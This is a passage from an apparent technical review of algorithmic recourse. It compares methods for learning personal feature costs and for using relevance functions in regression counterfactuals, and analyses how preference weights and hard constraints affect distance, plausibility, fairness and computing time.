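In simulations with randomly generated matrices and five questions, ReAP's recommendations had an average true cost of 0.01 on German Credit, compared with 0.03 for Wachter and colleagues' method, and 0.08 compared with 0.11 on bank marketing data. On student data, both averaged 0.05. A few answers can't determine the whole matrix. With 20 features, it has 210 separate entries, and ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 1,024 cases. ReAP can still improve on equal weights because it only has to learn roughly which directions of change have a high cost.

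Nguyen and colleagues also compared ReAP with their own implementation of PEAR, using ten questions each and simulated people whose true cost was a plain L1 distance. ReAP's paths had a lower cost on the credit records (0.81 against 0.96) and about the same cost on the census data. PEAR's formula without links is a weighted L1 distance, so it could have fitted the true cost exactly, although Nguyen and colleagues call this a test of robustness on the grounds that the true cost fits neither method's formula. The result therefore reflects how each method starts and chooses its questions more than which formula describes people better.

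### Asking about outcomes and fitting no weights

Kancheti, Vigneswaran and colleagues (2025), in *HARE*, drop the cost formula. They argue that people discover their preferences when they see real alternatives. In their example, someone with an income of 100 and a credit score of 20 says she would rather change her income. A method that follows this stated preference recommends an income of 150. But she may well prefer an income of 110 and a score of 25 once she sees that option, because a small improvement in the score replaces most of the raise.

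HARE takes a recommendation from any existing method and generates variations on it, pushing them apart so that they differ as much as possible. It then moves each one back in a straight line towards the person's own profile until it is just inside the approval boundary, so that it requires no more change than necessary in that direction. The person compares two of these options, then compares the one she prefers with the next, and so on through the set. Her final choice becomes the starting point for another round. She can stop whenever she finds an option she accepts.

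Kancheti and colleagues describe this as learning a personal distance, but the algorithm keeps only the option the user prefers. It therefore avoids the Bradley–Terry constant and any wrong assumption about how the burdens of separate changes add up. However, it learns nothing reusable. If the bank retrains its model next month, it can immediately give new advice to an applicant whose weights it has estimated, whereas a HARE user has to answer the questions again.

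With a budget of 30 questions, HARE asks more than PEAR or ReAP, though Kancheti and colleagues note that one earlier interactive method required over 300 numerical ratings from each user. They simulated each user by picking a random point on the approval boundary as that person's ideal, then measured its distance from the final recommendation. For one of the base methods on census incomes, this distance was 0.93 without questions, 0.69 after 30 questions in a single round and 0.58 after 30 questions spread over five rounds. Choosing randomly among the same kind of candidates gave 1.01, so the improvement came from the answers. Ten questions in a single round also gave 0.69, so the other twenty helped only when HARE generated new options between rounds.

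The simulated users preferred whichever option was closer to their ideal in Euclidean distance. This again weights features equally, but measures distance from the ideal instead of from the person's current situation. The main results also use ideals far from that situation, which puts the base methods at a disadvantage because most of them look for nearby changes.

### Asking nothing and offering several options

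A lender may have no chance to ask applicants questions, for example when it sends refusals by post. In *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021) describe a method that simulates many possible applicants and offers a set of recommendations chosen so that most of them would find at least one easy to follow.

Their software samples 1,000 cost functions. For each one, it picks a random subset of the features as changeable and treats changes to the rest as impossible. It then divides a preference score of 1 among the changeable features at random and makes changes to the preferred features cheaper. The cost of a given change is a random mixture of two measures, the number of steps (from school certificate to master's degree is two) and the shift in percentile that Ustun and colleagues proposed. For a set of recommendations *S*, the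 software then minimises the expected minimum cost:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\;\min_{s\in S}\;\mathrm{Cost}_i(s)$$

PEAR uses this quantity, with the sign reversed, to choose its questions. In the loan example, the expected cost is 2.4 if she is offered only the raise, and 1.35 if she can choose between the raise and the repayment. PEAR offers such a pair to learn from her choice, while Yadav and colleagues offer it as the advice. Their search starts with ten recommendations, makes small changes to two features at a time, and swaps in a new candidate only when it lowers the average.

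They tested the method with simulated users on census income data and the COMPAS reoffending data. The users' cost functions came from the same distribution but were hidden from the search. A user counted as satisfied if at least one recommendation in the set had a total cost below 1, on a scale where changing one feature costs at most 1. Coverage is the share of users who had at least one recommendation with no impossible change.

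| Method | Satisfied, census | Coverage, census | Satisfied, COMPAS | Coverage, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 2.5% | 8.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Ustun and colleagues | 49.9% | 56.9% | 65.8% | 66.6% |
| Yadav and colleagues | 75.8% | 79.2% | 83.7% | 83.7% |

Almost everyone with a feasible option was satisfied with it. On the census data, the share of satisfied users was 25.9 percentage points higher than with the best competing method, and coverage was 22.4 points higher, so most of the gain came from avoiding changes that people refuse to make. A single question about which features the applicant can't change would probably achieve much of this gain without any weights.

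DiCE does badly here because it optimises for variety in the features changed. When Yadav and colleagues ran one simple search with different objectives, optimising for variety satisfied no users, proximity satisfied 9.7% and expected minimum cost satisfied 49.8%. With their full search, optimising for expected minimum cost satisfied 68.8%. Varied options are useful only if they vary in ways that match how people's costs differ. They report good results with only three recommendations, and also with only 20 sampled cost functions, which makes the method practical for a letter.

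The simulated users had the kind of preferences that the search assumed. Yadav and colleagues also tested mismatches, such as sampling percentile costs for users whose true costs were based on the number of steps, and found little loss. Both cost types come from the same paper, though, and neither can represent someone for whom two changes go together.

They also ran a small test with people. Annotators saw the profiles and preference scores of 100 simulated users, imagined themselves in that position, and chose between a recommendation from this method and one from Ustun and colleagues' method. Each case received three annotations, and the majority preferred the new method in 57% of cases, the older one in 25%, and neither in the rest. Annotators found 60% of the new recommendations reasonable, compared with 33% of the older ones. This shows that people tend to agree with the method about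 which plan suits a given set of scores, but the scores were random, so the test could not show whether real applicants have preferences like these. A later version of the paper, *INSPIRE*, keeps expected minimum cost as its objective.

### Whether a labeller can stand in for the person

Evaluations seldom check whether the cost function makes sense. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark of recourse methods, measures the cost of a recommendation by its plain Euclidean distance from the person's data. In *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues argue that nobody had seriously benchmarked cost functions, either computationally or against human judgement. They propose four metrics to test whether popular cost functions meet the minimum requirements of a meaningful distance. They also extend existing methods by using large language models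 as stand-in labellers, with a prompt that describes what a sensible cost should respect.

Methods based on the Bradley–Terry model performed best, but only when Kenny and colleagues scaled them up with the language models' labels, and they recommend this combination in practice. Scale is needed because a model with 20 features has 190 pairs to compare, and each pair needs several answers to give reliable odds. A cost that depends on the starting value needs still more. A refused applicant will not answer a thousand questions about a loan, but a language model can do so in minutes.

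These labels describe what is difficult for people in general, as the experts' answers did in 2020. Suppose again that half of the applicants find a unit of income three times as hard to change as a unit of debt, and the other half find debt three times as hard. A labeller who represents the whole group will call each one harder half of the time. The fitted strengths, and therefore the weights, are then equal, so the L1 search returns a £12,000 rise in income for everybody. The half who find income harder put in 3.6 units of effort, when repaying £6,000 would have taken them 1.5. More labels make the average more precise but do not reduce this loss.

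An average of people's judgements works well where they agree. Almost anyone would say that opening a credit card is easier than paying off a debt, and a labeller can supply thousands of such judgements, which equal weights ignore. An average works badly for features such as credit score, on which Choudhury and colleagues' pilot participants disagreed. A language model could take the applicant's profile into account, but two applicants with identical data would still get identical weights, even if their circumstances differed. De Toni and colleagues, for example, describe someone whose monthly expenses are high because of an illness that the bank's data don't record.

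De Toni and colleagues note that experts or population data can supply PEAR's starting distribution, which each person's choices then correct. In their simulations, ten answers removed between 55% and 91% of the excess cost that remained when they used the average. They warn that the starting distribution may fit under-represented groups poorly, so members of those groups would have to answer more questions to get advice of the same quality.

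## Relevance of outcome values in regression

The feature weights described so far set how much a change in each input, such as income or debt, counts. In regression, where a model predicts a number, a person may also care more about some predicted values than others. Suppose a model values a house at £200,000 and the owner owes £250,000 on her mortgage. A valuation of £240,000 would still not cover the mortgage, while one of £300,000 would let her sell and move. Relevance-Aware Algorithmic Recourse (RAAR), a framework from 2024, takes such preferences into account in recourse for regression. Its developers criticize existing recourse methods for treating all domain values equally.

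RAAR's objection is similar to Mc Grath and colleagues' complaint about features, but it concerns the "domain", meaning the range of values that the predicted quantity can take. This usage comes from research on imbalanced regression, where the rare values matter most. According to *Imbalanced regression and extreme value prediction* (Ribeiro and Moniz, 2020), standard regression assumes that every value of the target variable is equally important. In their example, a forecast of 30 °C during wildfire season is equally wrong whether the true temperature is 20 °C or 40 °C, but the second error is far more dangerous. A method could fully address RAAR's objection and still give every input feature the same weight.

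### The trouble with a fixed target

The usual search for a regression counterfactual needs a single desired number, *y\**. In *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), the standard objective is still the one from Wachter and colleagues, which adds a penalty for missing *y\** to the distance from the original input. Someone has to choose *y\**, but few people have one exact figure in mind.

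Benchmarks choose the target outcome by rule. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of counterfactual methods, sets the regression target at the original prediction plus 20% of the outcome's range. If house prices in the data ran from £100,000 to £900,000, every owner would have to aim for £160,000 more. The owner of the £200,000 house would need £360,000, well beyond what she wants, and the owner of an £800,000 house would need £960,000, more than any house in the data is worth.

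One could instead ask for an increase of at least ε. Spooner, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Arbitrary Regression Models*, call such thresholds brittle. Suppose a new kitchen would raise the valuation to £280,000, an extension would raise it to £320,000, and no change would give a valuation in between. A search for an increase of at least £79,000 returns the kitchen, while a search for at least £81,000 returns the extension. A £2,000 difference that the owner would hardly notice in her request therefore leads to noticeably different building work. Spooner and colleagues point out that one cannot know beforehand which threshold is better.

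### From control points to a curve

Ribeiro and Moniz define a relevance function φ as a continuous function that maps each value of the target variable to a relevance between 0 (minimum) and 1 (maximum). Because the target can take infinitely many values, the user specifies only a few control points, each with a value, its relevance and the slope of φ there, and an algorithm computes the rest.

Ribeiro and Moniz use nitrogen dioxide on a road in Oslo as a worked example. A European directive treats hourly concentrations above 150 micrograms per cubic metre as dangerous, so that value gets a relevance of 1. The annual guideline of 40 gets 0, as does the lowest concentration, about 3. The curve has zero slope at all three points. Ribeiro and Moniz join the points with piecewise cubic polynomials that do not reverse direction between neighbouring points. An ordinary cubic spline can overshoot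 and produce relevance below 0 or above 1.

With zero slopes at both ends, the curve between a point of relevance 0 and a point of relevance 1 has a simple form. If *t* is the fraction of the way from the first point to the second,

$$\varphi = 3t^2 - 2t^3$$

The Oslo data use the logarithm of the concentration. On that scale, 100 micrograms lies 69% of the way from 40 to 150, which gives it a relevance of about 0.78.

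The house owner could set a relevance of 0 at £250,000, where she can only just repay the mortgage, and 1 at £300,000, where she can afford to move. A valuation of £260,000 then has a relevance of 0.10, £275,000 has 0.50 and £290,000 has 0.90. The curve is flat beyond the outermost control points, so valuations below £250,000 have a relevance of 0 and those above £300,000 have a relevance of 1.

### Relevance derived from the data

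If nobody can supply control points, Ribeiro and Moniz derive them from the distribution of the target variable, on the assumption that extreme values matter most. The median gets a relevance of 0, and the two ends of a boxplot's whiskers get 1. They use a version of the boxplot that allows for skew, measured by the medcouple (MC), which is zero for a symmetric distribution. With quartiles $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ and interquartile range IQR, the limits for a distribution with a long upper tail are

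$$\bigl[\,Q_1 - 1.5\,e^{-4\,MC}\,\mathrm{IQR},\;\; Q_3 + 1.5\,e^{3\,MC}\,\mathrm{IQR}\,\bigr]$$

On the Oslo data, the derived curve for high values starts to rise at 46.9 micrograms and reaches 1 at 116.3, close to the official figures, although 100 micrograms has a relevance of 0.93 instead of 0.78. Ribeiro and Moniz compared derived and official curves for airborne particles in Beijing, rural Germany and Oslo, and concluded that the two agree only if the sample matches the official limits. Where the air is usually dirty, a dangerous level may be close to the median and so count as unimportant.

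Relevance in this literature measures how important it is to predict a value accurately, not how desirable the value is. The Oslo pollutant concentrations with a relevance of 1 are the least desirable, so a search for recourse that treated high relevance as the goal would recommend more pollution.

This could easily go wrong with house prices. Suppose the quartiles in the owner's town are £180,000 and £300,000, the median is £220,000 and the medcouple is 0.3. The limits are then about £126,000 and £743,000. If the whiskers end at £130,000 and £740,000, both values get a relevance of 1. The owner's house, at £200,000, has a relevance of 0.13. The kitchen would raise its value to £280,000 but lower the relevance to 0.04, and the extension would raise its value to £320,000 but lower the relevance to 0.10. The quickest way to increase the relevance would be to reduce the house's value.

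The user can prevent this by marking only high values as relevant. Ribeiro and Moniz allow this, as does *UBL* (2016), an R package that implements relevance-based methods. But with only the upper whisker marked, the owner would need a valuation of £480,000 to reach a relevance of 0.5, because the curve is derived from how rare house values are in her town, not from what she needs to repay her mortgage. *DADIR* (2026) similarly criticises relevance-based methods for training regression models because their performance depends heavily on how the user defines the relevance function and on the threshold that separates rare values from normal ones.

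### Relevance in place of the target

To see what relevance can change in a search, put φ where the fixed target stood:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\;\; \lambda\,\bigl(1-\varphi(f(x'))\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

This is the simplest objective of the kind. For each candidate, the software computes the model's prediction, looks up its relevance on the curve, penalises the shortfall from 1, and adds the same distance term as before.

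The table compares it with a fixed target of £300,000 for the house owner, using her own control points and a λ of 10. The fixed-target column squares the gap to £300,000, measured in units of £50,000. All the figures are invented.

| Change | Valuation | Distance | Relevance | Score, fixed target | Score, relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | £200,000 | 0 | 0 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| redecorate | £245,000 | 0.8 | 0 | 12.9 | 10.8 |
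| new kitchen | £280,000 | 2.0 | 0.65 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| extension | £320,000 | 3.0 | 1 | 4.6 | 3.0 |

The fixed target favours the kitchen, because squared error penalises a valuation £20,000 too high as much as one £20,000 too low. Relevance favours the extension, which gives the owner everything she wants. A search can also get this right without relevance by using a one-sided penalty, like the hinge loss in DiCE, which ignores the overshoot and gives the extension the lower score, 3.0 against 3.6 for the kitchen.

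The two penalties give different results when λ is small. At a λ of 1, the fixed target favours redecorating, with or without the one-sided penalty, because £245,000 is much closer to £300,000 than £200,000 is. The owner would do the work and still be unable to repay the mortgage. With relevance, doing nothing scores lowest, because redecorating gains her nothing and the larger jobs add more distance than they save in penalty. The relevance penalty never exceeds λ, whereas a squared gap in pounds has no upper limit. λ is therefore the greatest distance the search will accept to take someone from a worthless outcome to a fully satisfactory one.

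Software can also accept a candidate only if its relevance reaches some threshold. If relevance only rises with the predicted value, this is equivalent to a fixed threshold on the prediction, so it has the brittleness that Spooner and colleagues describe. A relevance of at least 0.5, for example, is the same requirement as a valuation of at least £275,000. Ribeiro and Moniz similarly argue against cutting a numerical prediction into classes. If the true concentration is 151 and the limit is 150, a forecast of 200 falls in the right class and a forecast of 149 in the wrong one, though 149 is much closer.

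Relevance adds nothing for a yes-or-no decision, which has only two outcomes to value. It could matter when a lender's model sets the interest rate or loan size.

Other people's actions can also affect which outcome is worth aiming for. *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (Jabbari, 2026) considers people who compete for a limited resource, such as a fixed number of loans. If many of them follow their recommendations, the score needed for acceptance rises, and a person who reached the old target may still be refused. The framework therefore optimises both the recommended score and who receives a recommendation. In experiments on synthetic and real data, personal score targets could achieve higher validity at a higher recourse cost, while a common target generally gave a better trade-off at low to medium validity. A person's own relevance curve can't capture the effect of competition,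 because she doesn't know how many others are trying.

### Searching along a flat curve

A gradient search can get stuck where the relevance curve is flat. The owner's curve is level below £250,000, so a small improvement to a £200,000 house doesn't change the relevance. Only the distance term affects a search that starts there, so the search stays at the original house. Raising λ doesn't help, because λ multiplies a slope of zero.

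Spooner and colleagues met the same difficulty in a closely related framework. They score each predicted value with a "potential", a smooth function that says how much that value is worth as a counterfactual. Ribeiro and Moniz's relevance curves are smooth enough to qualify, provided that the person's current outcome does not already have the highest relevance the model can reach. The potentials that Spooner and colleagues use themselves have the form

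$$z^2 e^{-z^2},\qquad z=\frac{y-f(x)}{w}$$

for changes in the desired direction. The potential is zero at the current prediction $f(x)$, peaks at a distance *w* from it, and falls again beyond that. It therefore follows the person. With *w* at £100,000, the best valuation is £300,000 for a £200,000 house and £600,000 for a £500,000 house, whereas a relevance curve values £300,000 the same for both owners.

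Their search uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a quick-to-compute statistical approximation, called a surrogate, to the points already tried and uses it to choose the next one. The surrogate can approximate either the model's prediction or the potential itself. Suppose the potential is $y^2e^{-y^2}$ and the model returns 0 at one point and 2 at another. The potentials at these points are 0 and about 0.07, but a continuous model must return 1 somewhere between them, where the potential reaches its maximum of about 0.37. A surrogate of the prediction can find that point, which a surrogate of the potential may miss because both observed potentials are low.

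The test used a logistic regression on census incomes. It looked for changes that would lower the predicted probability of a high income to 50% for people under 30 whose probability was at least 90%. The search with a surrogate of the prediction reached the highest potential of the four methods within a few queries. Bayesian optimisation applied directly to the potential and a standard gradient-type method both did worse than random search. The surrogate search also changed weekly working hours by only 4.2 on average, compared with 10.2 to 12.3 for the others. However, the results were useless as advice because all four methods changed age by 15 to 18 years on average.

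In a second experiment, Spooner and colleagues used New York taxi trips and a model that predicts their duration. They asked what would make a 410-metre trip on a Monday morning longer by a given percentage. The search hit 20% and 50% almost exactly, but for a target of 100% it reached only 58%, even when it could change every feature. A brute-force check confirmed that some targets were out of reach. Deciding whether any input reaches a given set of outcomes is NP-complete in general, so no known method does it quickly in every case. If a search scores outcomes on a continuous scale instead of requiring a strict target, it can still return the best one it found when the target is out of reach.

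### RAAR's results

RAAR's developers tested on 15 datasets how relevance influences recourse. That is a broad test for regression, since Spooner and colleagues used two datasets, one of them for classification, and CEL has five for regression. RAAR's developers report recommendations comparable to those of well-known baselines, with greater efficiency and lower relative costs.

A lower average distance is a gain only among recommendations that reach outcomes of equal value to the person, because a search that values outcomes unequally can lower its average simply by recommending smaller changes. In the house example, relevance with a λ of 1 recommends no change, at a distance of zero, while the fixed target recommends redecorating, at a distance of 0.8, but neither owner can move. With a λ of 10, relevance recommends a change at a greater distance than the fixed target does.

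Whether relevance also speeds up the search is a separate question, because speed depends so much on the optimiser. Spooner and colleagues ran four search methods on the same potential and got very different results. Showing that relevance saves time would require running the same optimiser once with the relevance curve and once with a fixed target, and stopping both runs at equally good outcomes. Otherwise, the optimiser may account for the gain. A gain from relevance is at least plausible, since a curve with a flat top accepts a range of predictions, while a fixed target accepts only one.

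The model also has to be accurate at the values that the curve marks as most relevant, which are often rare. Ribeiro and Moniz illustrate this with two invented models that predict ten pollution levels. Both have a mean squared error of 0.460, but one is accurate for low concentrations and the other for high ones. Their measure, SERA, adds up the squared errors of all cases whose relevance is above a cutoff, then integrates over every cutoff from 0 to 1. This is equivalent to multiplying each squared error by the relevance of the true value and adding up the results. With the European limits as control points, the first model scores about 4.5 and the second about 0.02. If a house-price model resembled the first, an owner could spend months working towards a predicted price of £320,000 that no buyer would pay. Neither cost nor validity would reveal the error, because both take the model's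 prediction as given.

Independent checks of RAAR are scarce. CEL, published two years after RAAR, reimplements or includes 14 counterfactual methods, but not RAAR. Its main regression comparison covers only two methods, Spooner and colleagues' search and Wachter and colleagues' method. Furman and colleagues judge success by the average gap between the prediction and a fixed target, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues' method minimises, so the comparison can't show whether unequal outcome values help. The procedure in *RecourseBench* would be a good way to test RAAR's claims. It extracts each method's main claims, reruns the supporting experiments, and measures how far the new numbers depart from the published ones.

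### No substitute for feature weights

Even if RAAR's gains hold up everywhere, they are little evidence about how to weight input features, because preferences over outcomes and over features act on different parts of the objective. In the linear loan example, the refused applicant was 0.6 short of the threshold, and the L1 counterfactual with equal weights was to earn £12,000 more. Suppose a score 0.2 higher would also get her a better interest rate, and she values that outcome most. The gap becomes 0.8, and she would need to earn £16,000 more. With weights of 3, 1 and 2 for income, debt and savings, the counterfactual is to repay debt, and the larger gap raises the repayment from £6,000 to £8,000. So the value she places on the outcome changes the size of the gap, and the weights determine which feature she changes. Under L2, a larger gap scales up every change by the same factor.

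Limits on how far a feature can change can make this division less clear. If she owes only £4,000, she has to rely more on her income to reach the higher score. With a nonlinear model, a more ambitious outcome may also require a different direction of change.

The house owner needs both a relevance curve and feature weights. With her relevance curve and a λ of 10, the search selects the extension. But suppose she has no savings and finds building work twice as hard as the default distance implies. A weight of 2 on floor area raises the extension's score from 3.0 to 6.0, so the kitchen, at 3.2, becomes the better advice. A relevance curve can't capture this difficulty because it gives £320,000 the same relevance however she gets there.

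## What weighting costs in distance, validity, plausibility and computing time

Searches with and without feature weights often produce different recommendations for the same person. Which recommendation is closer to the person's data depends on whether the distance measure includes the weights.

### Each search wins by its own distance

Suppose the plain and weighted searches are both exact and choose from the same set of changes that the model would approve. Let *D* be the plain distance, *W* the weighted distance, *u* the change with the smallest *D* and *v* the change with the smallest *W*. Then $D(u)\le D(v)$ and $W(v)\le W(u)$ by definition. In the loan example, earning £12,000 more has the smaller plain distance (1.2 against 1.5), and repaying £6,000 has the smaller weighted distance (1.5 against 3.6). These inequalities hold in every experiment with exact searches, so a higher plain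 distance is not evidence against weights. A claim of lower cost, such as RAAR's, is hard to interpret without knowing which distance the testers used.

Experiments can still show how large the difference is, and the weights put a ceiling on it. Every plan's weighted distance lies between its plain distance times the smallest weight and its plain distance times the largest, so

$$w_{\min}\,D(v)\;\le\;W(v)\;\le\;W(u)\;\le\;w_{\max}\,D(u)$$

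Dividing by the smallest weight gives $D(v)\le (w_{\max}/w_{\min})\,D(u)$. With weights of 3, 1 and 2, the weighted recommendation can lie at most three times as far away as the equal-weight one. In the loan example it lies 1.25 times as far. The distance can come close to the limit. If income has weight 3 and debt has weight 1, and either one unit of income or 2.9 units of debt would change the decision, the weighted search picks the debt, at 2.9 times the plain distance. Where the weights multiply squared changes, the limit is $\sqrt{w_{\max}/w_{\min}}$.

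By the same argument, the equal-weight plan takes at most three times the weighted effort of the best plan for that person, though there is no such limit when a weight is infinite. If someone's weights all lie between 1 and 1.2, each search's plan is at most 20% worse than the best plan by the other's measure, so it hardly matters which search the lender uses.

Published averages can break these inequalities because most searches are heuristics that may miss the best answer. In *GeCo*, Schleich, Geng and colleagues (2021) tested a genetic search on classifiers whose best counterfactual they knew, and it came close to the optimal distances but did not match them. Such a gap is enough for a weighted run to find a counterfactual that is closer by plain distance than the one an equal-weight run finds, especially if, as Mc Grath and colleagues suggested, weights help a weak optimiser settle on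 a solution.

Average distances also mislead when the two searches succeed for different people. If a search fails for everyone who is far from approval, its average looks low because it covers only people who are closer. A weighted search that penalises implausible profiles instead of excluding them can also shorten the distance by accepting less plausible ones.

### Preference weights on loan data

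Budde and colleagues measured these effects on semi-synthetic loan data. They generated applicants from equations modelled on the German Credit dataset, in which income largely determines savings and the size of a loan affects its duration. Applicants could change their income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. The researchers had no data on real preferences, so they gave each applicant a random ranking of the four features and converted it into weights with the formula from the earlier section on stated weights.

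They compared two solvers. The first, which they call the oracle, used the equations, so raising someone's income also raised their savings. It tried a grid of 25 values per feature, kept only profiles at least as likely as the applicant's original one, and returned the approved profile with the lowest cost. Its results are exact only up to the spacing of the grid. The second, iCARMA, uses trained neural networks, one to choose which features a person should change and another to choose the amounts. It penalises unlikely profiles but does not exclude them.

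The table compares equal weights with linear weights, which rise evenly from the easiest feature to the hardest. The cost column excludes the weights. A profile counts as plausible if it is at least as likely as the original.

| Solver and weights | Approved | Plausible | Plain cost | Changes the last-ranked feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grid search, equal | 95.9% | 100% | 0.057 | 61.4% |
| grid search, linear | 95.9% | 100% | 0.072 | 44.3% |
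| trained solver, equal | 99.9% | 88.6% | 0.069 | 85.2% |
| trained solver, linear | 99.6% | 53.2% | 0.077 | 2.9% |

In the grid search, weighting could not change the approval rate, because finite weights reorder the candidates without removing any. The unweighted distance rose by 26%. If the weights ran from 1 to 7, as in the paper's illustration, it could have risen at most sevenfold if measured as a sum of squared changes, or about 2.6-fold if measured as the square root of that sum, so the increase was modest by comparison.

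The benefit was also modest. Because the rankings were random, the chance that an equal-weight recommendation changes the last-ranked feature is the average number of changed features divided by four. This implies that the grid search changed about 2.5 features per person and the trained solver about 3.4. When Budde and colleagues barred changes to the last-ranked feature, the grid search still found a plausible, approved profile for 79.6% of applicants. Only about 16% needed to change that feature, yet with linear weights, 44% were advised to change it. The squared cost is probably part of the reason, because, as in the L2 loan example, it favours a small change in a disliked feature over a slightly larger change elsewhere. Convex weights, which penalise the last feature far more than the others, reduced the figure to 39% at a plain cost of 0.070.

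The trained solver almost stopped recommending the last-ranked feature, but its plausibility fell from 89% to 53%. If about 16% of applicants have no plausible way to approval without that feature, a search that recommends it to only 3% must be sending some of that 16% to implausible profiles. Weighting alone doesn't explain a loss this large, since the grid search found plausible profiles for 95.9% of applicants with the same kind of weights. iCARMA uses a person's ranking both to weight the distance and to lower the probability that the network selects a disliked feature at all, while the penalty for implausibility stays the same.

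Scores gave similar results to rankings. Budde and colleagues assigned each applicant random feature ratings from 1 to 4 and ran the trained solver. Linear weights cut the share of recommendations that changed a least-preferred feature from 83% to 18%, but plausibility fell from 84% to 65%. Convex weights did worse than linear ones on every measure, with plausibility at 50% and least-preferred features changed in 19% of recommendations. Concave weights kept plausibility at 71% but changed those features in 23%. The choice among the three shapes had mattered much less for the grid search with rankings, so a lender that asks for scores has more tuning to do.

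The researchers then used data on real applicants from GiveMeSomeCredit, for which the true equations are unknown. They took a diagram of the links between features from De Toni and colleagues and ran only the trained solver. The changeable features were income, the number of property loans, the number of open credit lines and the share of available credit in use. The rankings were again random.

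| Changeable features and weights | Approved | Plausible | Plain cost | Changes the last-ranked feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four, equal | 88% | 95.6% | 0.579 | not reported |
| four, linear | 86.5% | 87.9% | 0.618 | 30% |
| three, equal | 76% | 88% | 0.55 | 40% |
| three, linear | 73% | 86% | 0.57 | 34% |

The losses here are much smaller than on the loan data, and so is the measurable gain. With three changeable features, weighting spared 6 people in 100 a change to their least preferred feature, but 3 in 100 lost a successful recommendation. With four features, the figure for equal weights is missing, so the benefit of the 7% increase in plain cost is unknown.

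### Ruling changes out

Hard constraints have much larger drawbacks than weights because they remove candidate counterfactuals. On the loan data, Budde and colleagues let each applicant change only a random subset of the four features.

| Changeable features | Grid search: approved | Trained solver: approved | Trained solver: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| four | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| three | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
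| two | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| one | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

When the grid search can't find a plausible profile, it returns nothing, whereas the trained solver returns an implausible one. The trained solver therefore seems to cope much better, but with two changeable features it gave at most 48% of applicants a recommendation that was both approved and plausible, fewer than the 54% whom the grid search served.

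When the researchers dropped the plausibility requirement from the grid search, its approval rate rose from 54% to 99% with two changeable features and from 22% to 88% with one. Most of the failures had therefore occurred because applicants could not reach a profile that both won approval and looked like an ordinary applicant's. In the equations, savings follow income closely, so someone who can raise savings but not income soon has a combination that few people have. In a further test, the grid search succeeded for 17% of applicants with one changeable feature when that feature was usually savings or loan duration, and for 26% when it was more likely to be income or loan amount.

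Budde and colleagues report that hard constraints have only a minor effect on cost, but that is largely because the averages leave out applicants for whom the search failed. The grid search's average cost rose from 0.057 with four features to 0.077 with one, but the one-feature average covers only the 22% of applicants for whom the search succeeded. Without the plausibility requirement, the one-feature search succeeded for 88% of applicants, and its average cost was 0.135.

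The trained solver also broke the inequality in the test that favoured income and loan amount. Its average plain cost fell from 0.065 with four changeable features to 0.062 with three, while its approval rate hardly changed. An exact search with fixed requirements couldn't find a lower cost with three features, because every plan that uses those three is also available with four. The trained solver's plausibility also fell, from 86% with four features to 71% with three.

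If a lender treats every refusal to change a feature as a strong dislike instead of barring the feature, the reported success rate stays at 96%, but fewer applicants may get advice they can follow. The grid search with linear weights recommends that 44% of people change the last-ranked feature. If applicants truly can't change it, little more than half of them get usable advice. About 80% do when the lender bars the feature, even though the reported rate is lower.

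No choice of weights helps the rest. Budde and colleagues suggest that governments or other third parties could take on part of the burden, but note that this would give people a reason to exaggerate their limits.

### Who loses options

Budde and colleagues simulated how constraints might fall unevenly on different groups. They kept the loan data, balanced the sample across gender and race, and assigned race at random so that it affected no other feature. They then allowed each person to change exactly two features. A "privileged" person was more likely to be able to change income and savings, and a "non-privileged" person the loan amount and duration. They assigned the privileged profile in three ways: at random, to the top quarter of earners, or to 90% of white and 5% of non-white applicants. As a baseline, everyone could change all four features.

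Women already faced higher costs and less plausible recommendations than men in the baseline. The gap widened even when the profiles were random, and widened further when they depended on income, which is correlated with gender in these data. When the profiles depended on race, gaps appeared between racial groups even though race affected nothing else about a person, and non-white women fared worst.

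Much of this gap comes from the study's assumptions. The researchers chose which group gets which options, and they acknowledge that the set-up may not match real life. Part of the widening from the baseline must also come from cutting everyone from four changeable features to two. The study used equal weights throughout, so it doesn't show whether preference weights narrow or widen such gaps. It does show that an audit in which everyone can change everything would miss a disparity that lies entirely in what people are able to change. An auditor who compares groups by plain distance, as Ustun and colleagues did with percentiles, would need to apply each person's hard constraints before measuring.

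### Computing time

The weights add almost no computing time, just one multiplication per feature each time the search scores a candidate. The computing time comes from the model, the plausibility requirement and solving the problem afresh for each person.

Budde and colleagues' grid search took over two hours on a laptop CPU to find counterfactuals for the loan applicants who could change three or four features. With 25 values per feature, four features give 390,625 combinations per person, three give 15,625 and two give 625, so hard constraints on which features can change save a lot of time. A finer grid took too long to run. The trained solver needed about ten minutes.

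Those ten minutes don't include training the solver, which requires a model of how the features influence one another, then 450 passes through the training data for rankings, or 900 for scores. The researchers also tuned the settings separately for each type of questionnaire and trained with ten random seeds, keeping the best result. They report no training time. The solver is trained for one particular classifier, so a bank that retrains its credit model would presumably have to train the solver again. But the bank doesn't need to know its applicants' preferences in advance, because training on random preferences worked about as well as training on the kind the test applicants had.

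Some models are hard to search whatever the weights. Artelt and colleagues collected known results on how long an exact search can take. Fast methods exist for a single decision tree and for a perceptron, which is a simple linear classifier. The problem is NP-complete or harder for neural networks with the common ReLU activation and for most combinations of several models. It becomes NP-complete even for the perceptron if the search must also respect a plausibility test that is itself a neural network. A bank with a linear scoring model can therefore face a hard search if it requires realistic profiles.

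Finding a near-optimal counterfactual is also hard. Artelt and colleagues prove that, for small ReLU networks, sums of decision trees and nearest-neighbour models with yes-or-no inputs, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result within any reasonable factor of the best one, even a factor that grows exponentially with model size. The proof assumes that P and NP differ, as most computer scientists believe. It covers the objective from Wachter and colleagues with any cost function whose values stay moderately bounded, so it applies to both weighted and unweighted distances.

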